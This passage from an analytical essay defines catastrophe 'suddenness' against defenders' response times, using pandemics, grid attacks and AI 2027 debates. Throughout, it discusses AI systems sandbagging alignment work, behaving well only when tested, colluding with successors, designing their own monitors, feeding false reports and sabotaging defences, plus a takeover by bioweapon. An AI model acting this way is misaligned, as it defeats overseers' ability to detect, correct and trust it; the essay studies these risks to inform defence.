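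These delays change which pandemics count as sudden. Suppose the 100-day vaccine also needed 60 days after authorization to reach its first 100 million doses. The response time would then be 160 days, and the six-day pandemic would be sudden again, with a ratio of 0.75. Even if everybody received a dose on day 100, a full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear, which could use up the 20-day margin. With the real COVID-19 dates, the slowest pandemic has a ratio of about 1.04 at 100 million doses and 0.85 at a billion, so it is sudden only at the higher number. Anyone who claims that a pandemic is no longer sudden should therefore state how many people the response has to reach.

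A response that misses the deadline can still save lives. CEPI describes COVID-19 as already unstoppable when the first vaccine received authorization, after more than 65 million recorded cases. Yet Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* cites modelling by Imperial College London in which vaccines available by April 2020 would have prevented 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Both figures depend on uncertain models of what would have happened otherwise. They still show how much a late response can matter when harm accumulates person by person, though a late response could save nobody after human extinction.

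### Forecasting what defenders can do

The defender-indexed definition is hard to apply because nobody knows how fast future defenders will be. According to CEPI, the fastest anyone had developed and approved a vaccine before COVID-19 was four years. A planner in 2019 who used that record would have overestimated the response time by a factor of about four and a half. They would have given the slowest pandemic in the table a ratio of 0.27 and called it sudden, even though a 326-day vaccine would have been faster. Planners can also underestimate the response time by treating the 100-day target as if it had already been met.

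Even a good forecast of the laboratory work would be incomplete. Melanie Saville of CEPI, quoted in Healio's *CEPI's moon shot* (2022), says that much depends on what triggers the response to an outbreak and how long it takes to vaccinate enough people. Response times to attacks by AI systems are likely to vary even more, depending partly on whether defenders have AI comparable to the attacker's. The programmer Vitalik Buterin thinks it plausible that they would.

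But a forecaster can often classify a catastrophe without knowing exactly how long defenders will take to respond. If a vaccine will take between 100 and 326 days to authorize, the 60-day pandemic is sudden, the 400-day one is not, and only the 120-day one is uncertain. A fixed clock would let the forecaster classify all three without estimating when the vaccine will be ready, but the forecaster would still need that estimate if a minister asked whether the country could stop any of them.

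### Sudden for whom?

Some defenders can respond much faster than others. *Modeling the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccination in Lebanon* reports that four months into the country's campaign, only 10.7% of the population had received at least one dose. Worldwide, vaccine shortages caused countries to miss the end-of-2021 coverage targets of 20% under the COVAX vaccine-sharing scheme and 40% under the World Health Organization. If speed is measured against the defenders, the same pandemic can therefore be sudden in Lebanon but not in a country that bought its doses early.

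For a local harm, it is enough to name the defender, but for a global catastrophe the relevant defender depends on how many have to succeed. Suppose three countries could respond in 100, 200 and 400 days to a catastrophe with a harm time of 250 days. If any one of them can stop it for everybody, perhaps by switching off the only computers involved, the response time is 100 days and the ratio is 2.5. If all three have to act, because the danger would persist in any country that did nothing, the response time is 400 days and the ratio is about 0.63. Averaging the three times would be misleading in either case.

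This makes the label harder to use, because "sudden for the slowest of the three countries whose cooperation is necessary" is too long for a headline. But diplomats can see from it which country needs help.

### The risk of complacency

A label that changes as defenders improve could also make people complacent. If officials called a pandemic that doubled every six days "no longer sudden", some listeners would conclude it was no longer dangerous. But a vaccine that took 100 days would leave a margin of 20 days, and a month-long argument over who should pay for the trials would eliminate it.

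There are good historical reasons for some confidence in institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. They add that institutions can improve and still fall behind, and that keeping pace isn't enough if the original safeguards were poor. A defender that has cut its response time from 40 days to 20 may feel much safer, but if attacks now take 10 days instead of 60, the ratio of attack time to response time has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5.

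Publishing the ratio and the margin with the label would help, because "20 days to spare if nothing goes wrong" is much less reassuring than "not sudden". But people who repeat a label often drop the figures attached to it, so this wouldn't fully solve the problem. A permanent label also has a risk, because people may decide that working on faster vaccines is pointless if every pandemic lasting under 180 days counts as sudden however good vaccines become.

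### Catastrophes that nobody stopped

Defining suddenness by how fast defenders can respond can also seem circular, because every completed catastrophe is one that nobody stopped in time. If that were enough to make a catastrophe sudden, all of them would be, and "sudden" would mean only that a catastrophe had happened.

But the definition depends on whether a defender could have stopped the event, so the measure should be how fast the defender was able to respond, even if it actually responded more slowly. Take the earlier grid operator that needs 24 hours to stop a 48-hour attack, and suppose it has shown this speed in exercises. When the real attack comes, the operator detects it on schedule, but its directors spend two days arguing about the cost of a temporary blackout, and the grid is lost. The ratio is still 2, so the attack was not sudden for this operator, whose directors had time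 to stop it. The attack was sudden for the slower operator, which needed 60 hours and could lose its grid even if it followed every procedure correctly.

The two failures need different remedies. The first operator should perhaps give its engineers authority to disconnect the system without asking the board. The second needs quicker detection or better tools. Somebody who called both attacks sudden because both succeeded might buy the first operator monitoring equipment it didn't need.

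There have to be limits on what we say defenders "could" have done. Hardly any catastrophe will count as sudden if we imagine defenders who always agree at once and never make mistakes, but the circularity returns if we assume they could only have done what they did. A reasonable compromise is to hold fixed the staff, equipment and legal powers the defender had when the attack began, and to assume it performs about as well as it does in realistic exercises. If the directors also argue for two days in every exercise, those two days belong in the response time. So does a legally required notice period, unless the defender had the power to waive it.

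This still requires some judgment, especially when a defender has never practised for anything similar. An investigator can limit this by writing down the expected response time before an attack, so that nobody can shift the estimate afterwards to avoid embarrassment.

### Slow harm and slower institutions

When speed is measured against the defenders, a slow harm can count as sudden if institutions respond too slowly, as in the earlier example of a thirty-year loss of influence. The 400-day pandemic also counted as sudden by the standard of 2019, and that changed only because vaccine makers became faster.

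Climate research has a related case. PreventionWeb's *New report calls for attention to abrupt impacts from climate change* describes a later National Research Council report, which found that steady, gradual physical change can have abrupt effects on infrastructure and ecosystems once it crosses critical thresholds. For example, the sea might be 30 centimetres below the top of a city's harbour wall and rising by a centimetre a year, which gives the city 30 years before the water comes over. If the city needs 35 years to agree on, fund and build a new wall, the ratio of time available to time needed is about 0.86, and the flood is sudden for that city even though it was predictable.

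Anyone who finds "sudden" an odd word for this could instead say that the sea rose too fast for the city. This wording still compares the sea's speed with how fast the defender could respond, without implying that the water arrived overnight.

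## Whether defenders will have AI as fast as the attacker's

Measuring speed by how fast defenders can respond makes fewer catastrophes count as sudden only if defenders get capable AI in time. Several writers debated whether they would in 2025 when arguing about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending people keep control of AI, and in the "race" ending an AI system kills everyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later stressed that 2027 was only their most likely year for AI with general human ability, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Whether defenders get AI in time depends more on the time between events than on their dates.

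### The race ending

A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to do AI research. By September 2027 its system Agent-4 is better at this research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, and one sign of this is that adding random noise to it improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

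Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, which AI 2027 describes as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. During 2028 Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government and directs the building of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. It also makes a secret deal with DeepCent's AI, which is misaligned too, and in 2029 a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

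The killing would be sudden under almost any fixed time limit. The attack comes about 30 months after superintelligence, but in AI 2027's account people probably lose their last chance to prevent it around the end of 2027. The harm time, counted from Agent-4's arrival in September, is therefore at most four months. Anyone who thinks people could still have defended themselves in 2028 or 2029 would get a much longer harm time.

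### New powers for one side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but objects to its ending. He argues that in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, scientists have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

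Buterin's first case is disease. He estimates that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps could cut airborne transmission by a factor of 4. Passive tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can isolate, would cut it by a further factor of 3, and strengthening the airways' immune defences would cut it by another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, within the 10 to 20-fold range he suggests.

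He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each measles case would otherwise infect 15 people, an 18-fold cut reduces that to 0.83, so the outbreak dies out. A tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, leaves 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing.

The multiplication also assumes that people use all three measures nearly everywhere. Suppose half of transmission happens in buildings that nobody has refitted. Better air then cuts total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, the three measures together cut it by a factor of about 7, and each measles case still infects two people. Buterin's inputs are rough guesses, but his conclusion depends on getting the equipment into most buildings before an attack.

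Buterin also relies on early detection. Standard PCR tests can't find an unknown virus because they copy only known genetic sequences. Instruments that read any sequence in the environment could find one, and he thinks they would make it hard for a weapon to spread around the world unnoticed. He admits that his argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. He also doesn't promise people a clean victory, but he hopes that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

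In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the AI 2027 story. He still thought people would be in a grim situation, facing an opponent that was both more skilled and in a stronger position.

### Software and persuasion

Buterin expects defenders to win in software eventually. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of flaws, but once developers had similar tools, they could check every new version and fix its flaws before releasing it. He expects some bugs to survive, especially where people struggle to specify what they want a program to do, but not bugs that give an attacker control of a life-support system.

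Buterin concedes that many very capable security experts are less optimistic. His chart of falling bug rates is thin evidence because it comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. His better argument uses the scenario's own numbers. If 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't secure critical software, he writes, superintelligence may be much less powerful than the scenario depicts. But in the race ending those copies work for the attacker, so they might be able to secure a hospital's computers and choose not to.

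A country with clean air and secure software could still lose if its leaders were persuaded that it had no need to defend itself. Buterin therefore wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that someone talking to a superintelligent persuader has a slightly less intelligent analyst on their side. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He admits that it would be very difficult to get such tools to everybody within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs.

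Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a kind of persuasion that would be hard for these tools to catch. They write that their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 gains trust mainly by giving excellent advice for months, and an analyst looking for manipulation might find nothing wrong with most of that advice.

Buterin names three preconditions for his countermeasures to save more than a small community of hobbyists:

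1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 can't immediately hack and disable the defences of every other country or city.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

He thinks the first could hold or fail, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. In the race ending, the first and third both fail because the AI has captured governments and the media by 2030. Kokotajlo replies that even if all three held, they might prevent only a quick defeat. For example, France could still have to fight an army of robots built in the United States and China, even if no AI could hack its power grid.

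### Who is left to defend

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including a biological attack, but he doubts such a rival would exist. The leading AI's owners could drive competitors out of business with better products, or absorb them. Even in the more hopeful slowdown ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects.

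If a rival did survive, he thinks it probably still couldn't overcome a six-month lead. The stronger AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months. A company that started two months behind and spent four months on alignment would be six months behind.

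The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo works with, has since explored a closer race. Several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and the project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines OpenBrain with two rivals only a month behind. One rival builds a mostly aligned AI. The misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they bargain instead. People survive, but they and their AI get only a quarter of the resources of space.

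The scenario shows how a short lag might help, but it differs from AI 2027 in other ways. Alignment is slightly easier, the government is more competent, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario's author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises.

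The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a problem that a shorter lag wouldn't solve. In AI 2027, all the defensive technology comes from AI, and the best AIs are allied with one another. If a defence stood in their way, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He doubted that hundreds of AI companies would prevent this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

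Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why anyone should expect defences to exist beforehand. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead, he wrote, somebody should already have built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by other AIs. He also wrote that COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences. His examples are a good reason not to rely on people to build and use the defences they could, but defences are sometimes ready in time, as the Marburg vaccine candidate was for Rwanda's outbreak.

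Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, disputed the importance of the six months. Broad physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, and he thought an AI takeover would take years too, so a six-month delay "seems fine". If he is right, even one laboratory solving alignment would help a great deal, and merging every project into one would be a mistake.

### Lag, deployment and preparation

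Davidson and Kokotajlo are comparing different parts of the same sum. Start the clock when the attacker's AI becomes capable of preparing a takeover. The defenders get comparable AI after some lag and then need time to deploy their defences. The defences arrive in time if:

Defenders' lag + deployment time < attacker's preparation time

For the speed ratio and the margin, preparation counts as harm time, and lag plus deployment as response time. These cases are illustrative, with all times in months:

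| Defence | Lag | Deployment | Preparation | Speed ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit buildings | 6 | 24 | 36 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Refit buildings | 6 | 24 | 12 | 0.4 | −18 |
| Refit buildings | 0 | 24 | 12 | 0.5 | −12 |
| Repair software | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.57 | −3 |
| Repair software | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Davidson is right that defenders can start six months late and still finish in time if the attacker needs three years, since refitting the buildings takes them two. If the attacker needs only one year, the lag makes no difference, because even defenders who started on the same day would finish a year too late. Slow physical work helps defenders only if it delays the attacker more than it delays them. A software repair might take only a month, so a six-month lag there can decide whether defenders finish in time.

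AI 2027 is a close call by this test if Buterin is right that people could still act after 2027. The attack comes 30 months after superintelligence, so defenders with a lag of 6 months and a deployment time of 24 months would finish just as it began. If AI 2027 is right that people lost control by the end of 2027, nobody had time to refit anything.

The attacker can also change the preparation time. Consensus-1 waits unusually long because waiting improves its chances, but waiting would hurt its chances if defenders were gaining strength faster than it was. An AI that saw defenders six months from finishing their preparations might attack early. The attack would be more likely to fail because the AI would have fewer robots and weapons, but defenders couldn't count on the full 36 months.

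The test also overestimates defenders if the attacker keeps improving during the lag. By mid-2028 in the scenario, Agent-5's copies have experienced a subjective century in six months. Defences that would have stopped the attacker in January could be useless by July. Physical barriers should remain effective longer than most defences. A filter that removes tiny particles can stop an airborne virus however capable its designer was, although a more capable designer might choose a weapon that doesn't travel through the air.

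Defenders sometimes start ahead. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability appearing in the leading AI models and bad actors being able to use it. If defenders have an 18-month start, their lag is −18 months. A defense that takes 24 months to deploy would then be in place 6 months after the attacker gets the capability, which is soon enough even if the attacker needs only 12 months to prepare. The buffer may be much shorter, since adversaries can match leading systems within months, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. There may be no buffer against a misaligned AI that is itself the leading system, since it has the new capabilities first.

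Nobody has good measurements for this calculation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), efforts to make societies more resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested, and the balance between offensive and defensive AI remains uncertain.

### Defenders that work for the attacker

Even with no lag, the defence can fail if the defending AI is misaligned. An AI that secretly helps the attacker may prevent the defenders' response from ever taking effect.

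The grid operator in the earlier example spends 10 of its 24 hours of response time noticing the attack. If it bought a monitoring AI that noticed almost immediately, its response time would fall to 14 hours, and a 48-hour attack would have a ratio of about 3.4. But if the AI were working with the attacker, it would report that everything was normal. The operator's staff, who would be checking the grid less closely because they had the AI, would take 40 hours to notice the attack themselves and another 14 to understand it, decide what to do and act. The response would then take 54 hours, the ratio would be 0.89, and the operator would lose a grid that it would have saved without the AI.

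Estimates of response time should therefore assume an AI's help only with jobs that people have good reason to expect it to do, and the AI's own assurances aren't a good enough reason. For other jobs, the estimate should be how long the response would take without the AI's help, including any time lost because people had come to rely on it.

Practice drills can't settle whether defenders can rely on their AI. They can reveal that an honest system misses one attack in ten, but a misaligned system may behave well whenever it recognises a drill. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises tests because they are shorter and simpler than its usual work, and it behaves well during them. OpenBrain later appears to have a very fast defence against Agent-5, because Agents 2, 3 and 4 monitor it. But Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

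People might notice if an AI failed to build useful defences. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts write their own list separately. If the experts had an excellent idea the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. He admitted a company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

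Kokotajlo replied that an AI could conspicuously pursue many defensive projects except the ones that would stop it. He compared this to OpenAI, which doesn't lead the way on reforms that would limit its own power. Outsiders can't agree on whether that is sinister or merely a difference in priorities, so nothing happens. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the comparison understated a company's power over its own AI. He said that if everybody at OpenBrain insisted on the defences, it would be more like the US government and most of civil society jointly pressuring OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining that the leaders trusted the AI and a few employees were worried.

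Sabotage could also be much harder to spot than a missing project. A commenter called Viliam imagined an AI inventing a filter that stops every virus except the one the AI plans to release. The filter would pass any test with a known virus, and everyone who installed it would believe the defence was complete.

Having several AIs might help if one of them reported the others. Finnveden expected misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would make a deal with people instead, since people have courts and contracts to back their promises, while AIs planning a coup would have to trust proven liars. Finnveden doubted that people would make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, and thought that sufficiently advanced AIs might make accusations that people couldn't judge. Davidson came to agree that the AIs would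 eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not. Even an honest informant would speed up the response only if people could quickly tell that it was honest.

### Late adoption by governments

Public institutions may be slow to use defensive AI even when a trustworthy system exists. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) describes a US government falling behind the private sector because it lacks technical staff, buys technology slowly, runs old computer systems and gives officials little reward for trying something new. The same one-year delay can leave a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before, though nearly 60% of those with known status were still in pilot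 or pre-deployment stages. Federal budgeting also starts 18 months before the financial year. If an agency had to wait that long for money before starting the 24-month refit, its six-month margin against a 36-month preparation would become a 12-month shortfall. Emergency funding could shorten the wait, but Forethought warns that agencies adopting AI in a crisis may skimp on security and testing, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to get in.

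## The objection that both sides speed up and the gap stays the same

Even if defenders get AI as capable as the attacker's and start using it just as promptly, they may be no better off than before. If AI makes both attacks and responses ten times as fast, defenders' speed relative to attackers is unchanged, and it can seem pointless to adjust the meaning of "sudden" for faster defenders.

### The algebra

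Call the harm time H, the response time R and the factor by which both sides speed up k. After an even speed-up:

New speed ratio = (H ÷ k) ÷ (R ÷ k) = H ÷ R

New margin = (H ÷ k) − (R ÷ k) = (H − R) ÷ k

The factor k cancels out of the ratio but not out of the margin. For the grid operator that needs 24 hours to stop a 48-hour attack, a tenfold speed-up has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
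| Harm time | 48 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Response time | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Speed ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Margin | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Sudden under a 24-hour limit? | No | Yes |
| Sudden for this operator? | No | No |

The objection is right that an even speed-up preserves the ratio of attack time to response time, so it doesn't change the number of events that count as sudden under the defender-indexed definition. But it does increase the number that count as sudden by the clock. If both sides become ten times faster, a 24-hour limit also covers attacks that used to take between 24 and 240 hours. The two definitions therefore diverge further even though neither side has gained on the other, so the objection doesn't make the choice between them less important.

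The smaller margin also leaves less room for delays. Suppose a telephone fault delays the operator by three hours. Before the speed-up, the operator would still have finished in 27 hours, with 21 to spare. Afterwards, the operator needs 5.4 hours, but the grid can no longer be saved after 4.8. The ratio of 2 is a reliable guide only if delays from mishaps and every stage of the response, including any that people insist on handling themselves, also become ten times shorter.

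There is also no particular reason to expect the two factors to be equal. If they differ:

New ratio = old ratio × (defence speed-up ÷ attack speed-up)

An operator that starts with a ratio of 2 can still save the grid if its response speeds up somewhat less than attacks do. If attacks become ten times as fast and its response six times as fast, it has 4.8 hours and needs 4, which is a ratio of 1.2. If its response becomes only four times as fast, it needs 6 hours and fails to save the grid.

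### More attacks in the same year

This algebra describes a single attack, but AI might also give attackers opportunities more often. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats the open vulnerabilities in a piece of software as a queue. New vulnerabilities join the queue, and each one leaves when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it. The number in the queue is the "attack surface".

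In their simplest version, new vulnerabilities arrive at an average rate λ. Defenders can patch at a rate αλ, however long the queue is. Attackers exploit vulnerabilities at a rate βλN, where N is the number open, because more openings give them more chances. Yun and colleagues set λ to 5, α to 0.5 and β to 0.005, then multiplied the rates by four to represent AI:

| Case | New vulnerabilities | Patching capacity | Average attack surface | Successful exploits |
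|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 42.48% | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 42.48% | 8.24 |
| AI for attack only | 20 | 2.5 | 80.54% | 13.23 |

The rates are per unit of time. The percentages compare the queue's length with a reference length and don't mean that 42.48% of the software is vulnerable.

The attack surface stays the same in the even case because the arrival rate cancels out. When the queue is steady, arrivals equal departures, so λ = αλ + βλN, which gives N = (1 − α) ÷ β. Similarly, when a film of a post office queue is played at four times normal speed, the queue stays the same length, but four times as many people pass through it each minute.

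Attackers exploit about 41% of new vulnerabilities in both of the first two cases, and about 66% when only they have AI. So if both sides speed up equally, each vulnerability is as likely to be exploited as before, but the number of successful exploits quadruples. A company might cope with that if each exploit does limited damage. It would be much worse if a single success were enough to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, five attempts a year give a 4.9% chance of at least one success, and twenty give 18.2%.

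The result depends on new vulnerabilities arriving four times as fast. If AI accelerated only patching and exploitation, defenders could patch 10 vulnerabilities for every 5 that arrived. In a separate run with 100 arrivals per unit of time, Yun and colleagues found that defenders with twice the capacity they needed kept the average queue below one vulnerability and suffered 0.29 breaches, while those with just enough capacity suffered 6.79. Whether AI produces and uncovers new flaws faster therefore matters as much as how quickly defenders fix them.

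These illustrative numbers are not quite consistent. If 5 vulnerabilities arrive and attackers exploit 2.06, defenders have to patch 2.94 to keep the queue steady, but they have capacity for only 2.5. The paper's introduction also claims that exploits can rise more than proportionally when both sides speed up equally, but in its example they rise exactly fourfold. The finding that the attack surface stays constant is more reliable than the individual figures, because it would follow from speeding up every part of almost any such process by the same factor.

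### Faster traders with the same profits

Financial markets have already been through a race like this. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Cramton, Budish and Shim studied firms whose computers trade within milliseconds. Their main example is a futures contract and a fund that follow the same index of American shares. The two prices normally move together, but not from one millisecond to the next. When the futures price rises, a fast enough trader can buy the fund before its price catches up, sell the futures, and keep the difference.

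The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, reports that traders closed opportunities much faster as firms competed to be first. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but was just as profitable.

This race fits the objection's pessimistic view. Each firm had reason to buy faster equipment, since a slower firm would lose the trade, but buying it did nothing to end the race. Cramton and colleagues blamed the design of the market, in which exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. They proposed that exchanges instead collect orders and auction them at regular intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second, at a single price for everybody. A firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, which is 1% of the time. If the news arrived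 earlier, firms would have to compete on price.

The comparison between trading and catastrophe is weak for two reasons. A trader who loses one race misses a small profit and can try again a moment later, but people who permanently lose control of the future can't try again. Traders also do much the same job, so a faster cable helps any of them in the same way. Attackers and defenders do different jobs, so AI could easily help one more than the other. For example, an attacker may need to find only one way into a network, while the defender has to test a repair on ten thousand machines.

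The remedy also doesn't fully apply to AI. An exchange can impose its timetable on every trader, but nobody can require a misaligned AI to attack at regular intervals. Defenders can slow down only the systems they control, for example with Luuk's authorization delays.

Some harms also leave no time to respond. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is a preliminary study by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. It assumes that nobody can intercept certain irreversible actions once an AI system commits to them. Under that assumption, monitoring the system while it runs has no effect on whether such an action eventually happens. If we count from the moment the system commits, the harm time is zero, so the speed ratio is zero however fast the defender is.

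Nagaraj and Lee also model attackers and defenders who both use AI and keep improving. Defenders have to keep upgrading their detection as attackers get better, whereas removing a dangerous function altogether protects them against every later attacker. This conclusion depends heavily on whether people can intercept an action. If they can catch it halfway or reverse it, the speed of detection matters again.

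### When doubling both sides changes the winner

The objection assumes that only the proportion between attack and defence matters. Scholars of war have sometimes assumed the same about military spending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a definition under which the balance is 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. This implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million.

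Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. If it can afford to wall only half the border, an attacker can go around. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. Partly because of the cost, France didn't extend the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, along its border with Belgium, and in 1940 Germany invaded by going around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

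In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, further investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low, because the attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered. Once investment is high, the defender has few places left uncovered, and further investment tends to help the defender instead.

A simple illustration shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender search it independently, each finds the same share of the flaws, and the defender fixes everything it finds before the attacker can use it. If that share is p, the attacker is left with an average of 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws:

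| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The two sides are equally good at searching in every row, but the attacker does best in the middle. The defender is much worse off if AI raises both from 10% to 50%, but much safer if it raises both from 50% to 99%. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect progress in AI to increase the number of vulnerabilities that both sides can discover, so their pattern could apply even if attackers and defenders have identical tools.

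The defender recovers in this illustration because there are only 100 flaws. In the queueing model, new ones keep arriving and the defender never recovers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a result for each situation. It assumes that repairs work and last, and that each round of testing has some minimum chance of finding any particular attack that still works. With a finite list of attacks, defenders eventually block them all. If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 1% chance of being found per round, 1,152 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none remains. If the list keeps growing, defenders eventually block any given attack, but there may always be another that they haven't blocked yet.

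Not every kind of conflict follows the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that missile defence probably doesn't meet their conditions for it, while defence against swarms of drones might. Their models are about how much each side invests, so they apply to speed only if faster searching lets each side search more before the attack, as it would if the date of the attack stayed fixed. If both sides searched ten times as fast but the attack came in a tenth of the time, the defender would have searched no more than before.

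### Defences that give attackers more to gain

Building more defences can also make attacking them more worthwhile. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much AI to use. The attacker's AI makes every attack more powerful and also wears down the defences it meets, for instance by learning to evade a detector. This second effect is zero when the defender uses no AI and grows as the defender uses more.

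Bono writes the chance of a breach as:

Chance of breach = q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, h is the power of the attack, d is the amount of defensive AI, s is the quality of the information it works from, and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of defence. More attacking AI raises h and lowers δ.

He then compares the effects of adding a little attacking AI and a little defensive AI. This "arms race ratio" is above 1 when the extra attacking AI has more effect, so a high value is bad for the defender, unlike a high speed ratio. Suppose q₀ is 0.5, δ and s both start at 1, and the first unit of attacking AI raises the power of attacks and wears down defences, each at a rate of 0.5. For an attacker who has not yet used any AI, the arms race ratio is then 0.5 + d. The defender has the advantage while d is below 0.5, the two sides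 are level at 0.5, and the ratio is 1.5 when d reaches 1.

The defender still has a reason to use AI. If the attacker uses none, raising d from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 33%. But this also gives the attacker more to gain from starting to use AI. In Bono's model, the attacker often invests more against moderate defences and less against very strong ones, because breaking through those is no longer worth the investment. If the attacker's AI wears defences down quickly enough, both sides end up spending heavily.

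Much of this follows from giving the attacker two ways to benefit from AI and the defender only one. Defensive AI never makes the attacker's tools themselves less effective. Bono anticipates part of this complaint by considering defenders who use AI to attack their own systems and find the weaknesses first. He thinks that this would help, but that attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to change live systems without breaking them. That seems fair for a hospital or a power grid, but less convincing for software that its developers can test thoroughly before anyone uses it.

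The defender can also improve its position without buying more AI. Bono considers an organisation that divides a fixed amount of attention among many points of attack. If the initial arms race ratio is 0.5 with one point of attack, it is 5 with ten, provided that nothing learned at one helps at the others. If every warning is fully useful at all ten, the ratio stays at 0.5. If warnings are half as useful elsewhere, it is about 0.91, which still favours the defender. Two organisations with equally good AI could therefore do very differently if only one shares warnings between its points of attack.

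### Making an attack not worth the effort

The attacker in Majumdar and Chavan's model can decide not to attack at all. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing a response. Here the defender moves first:

1. The defender chooses a discovery rate m, which is how quickly it finds a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and a repair rate μ, which is how quickly it ends a successful attack.
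2. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to spend searching. Each unit of effort costs c and finds the vulnerability at a rate r.
3. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise the attacker gains v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1 ÷ μ on average.

The attacker does best by staying away when:

m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

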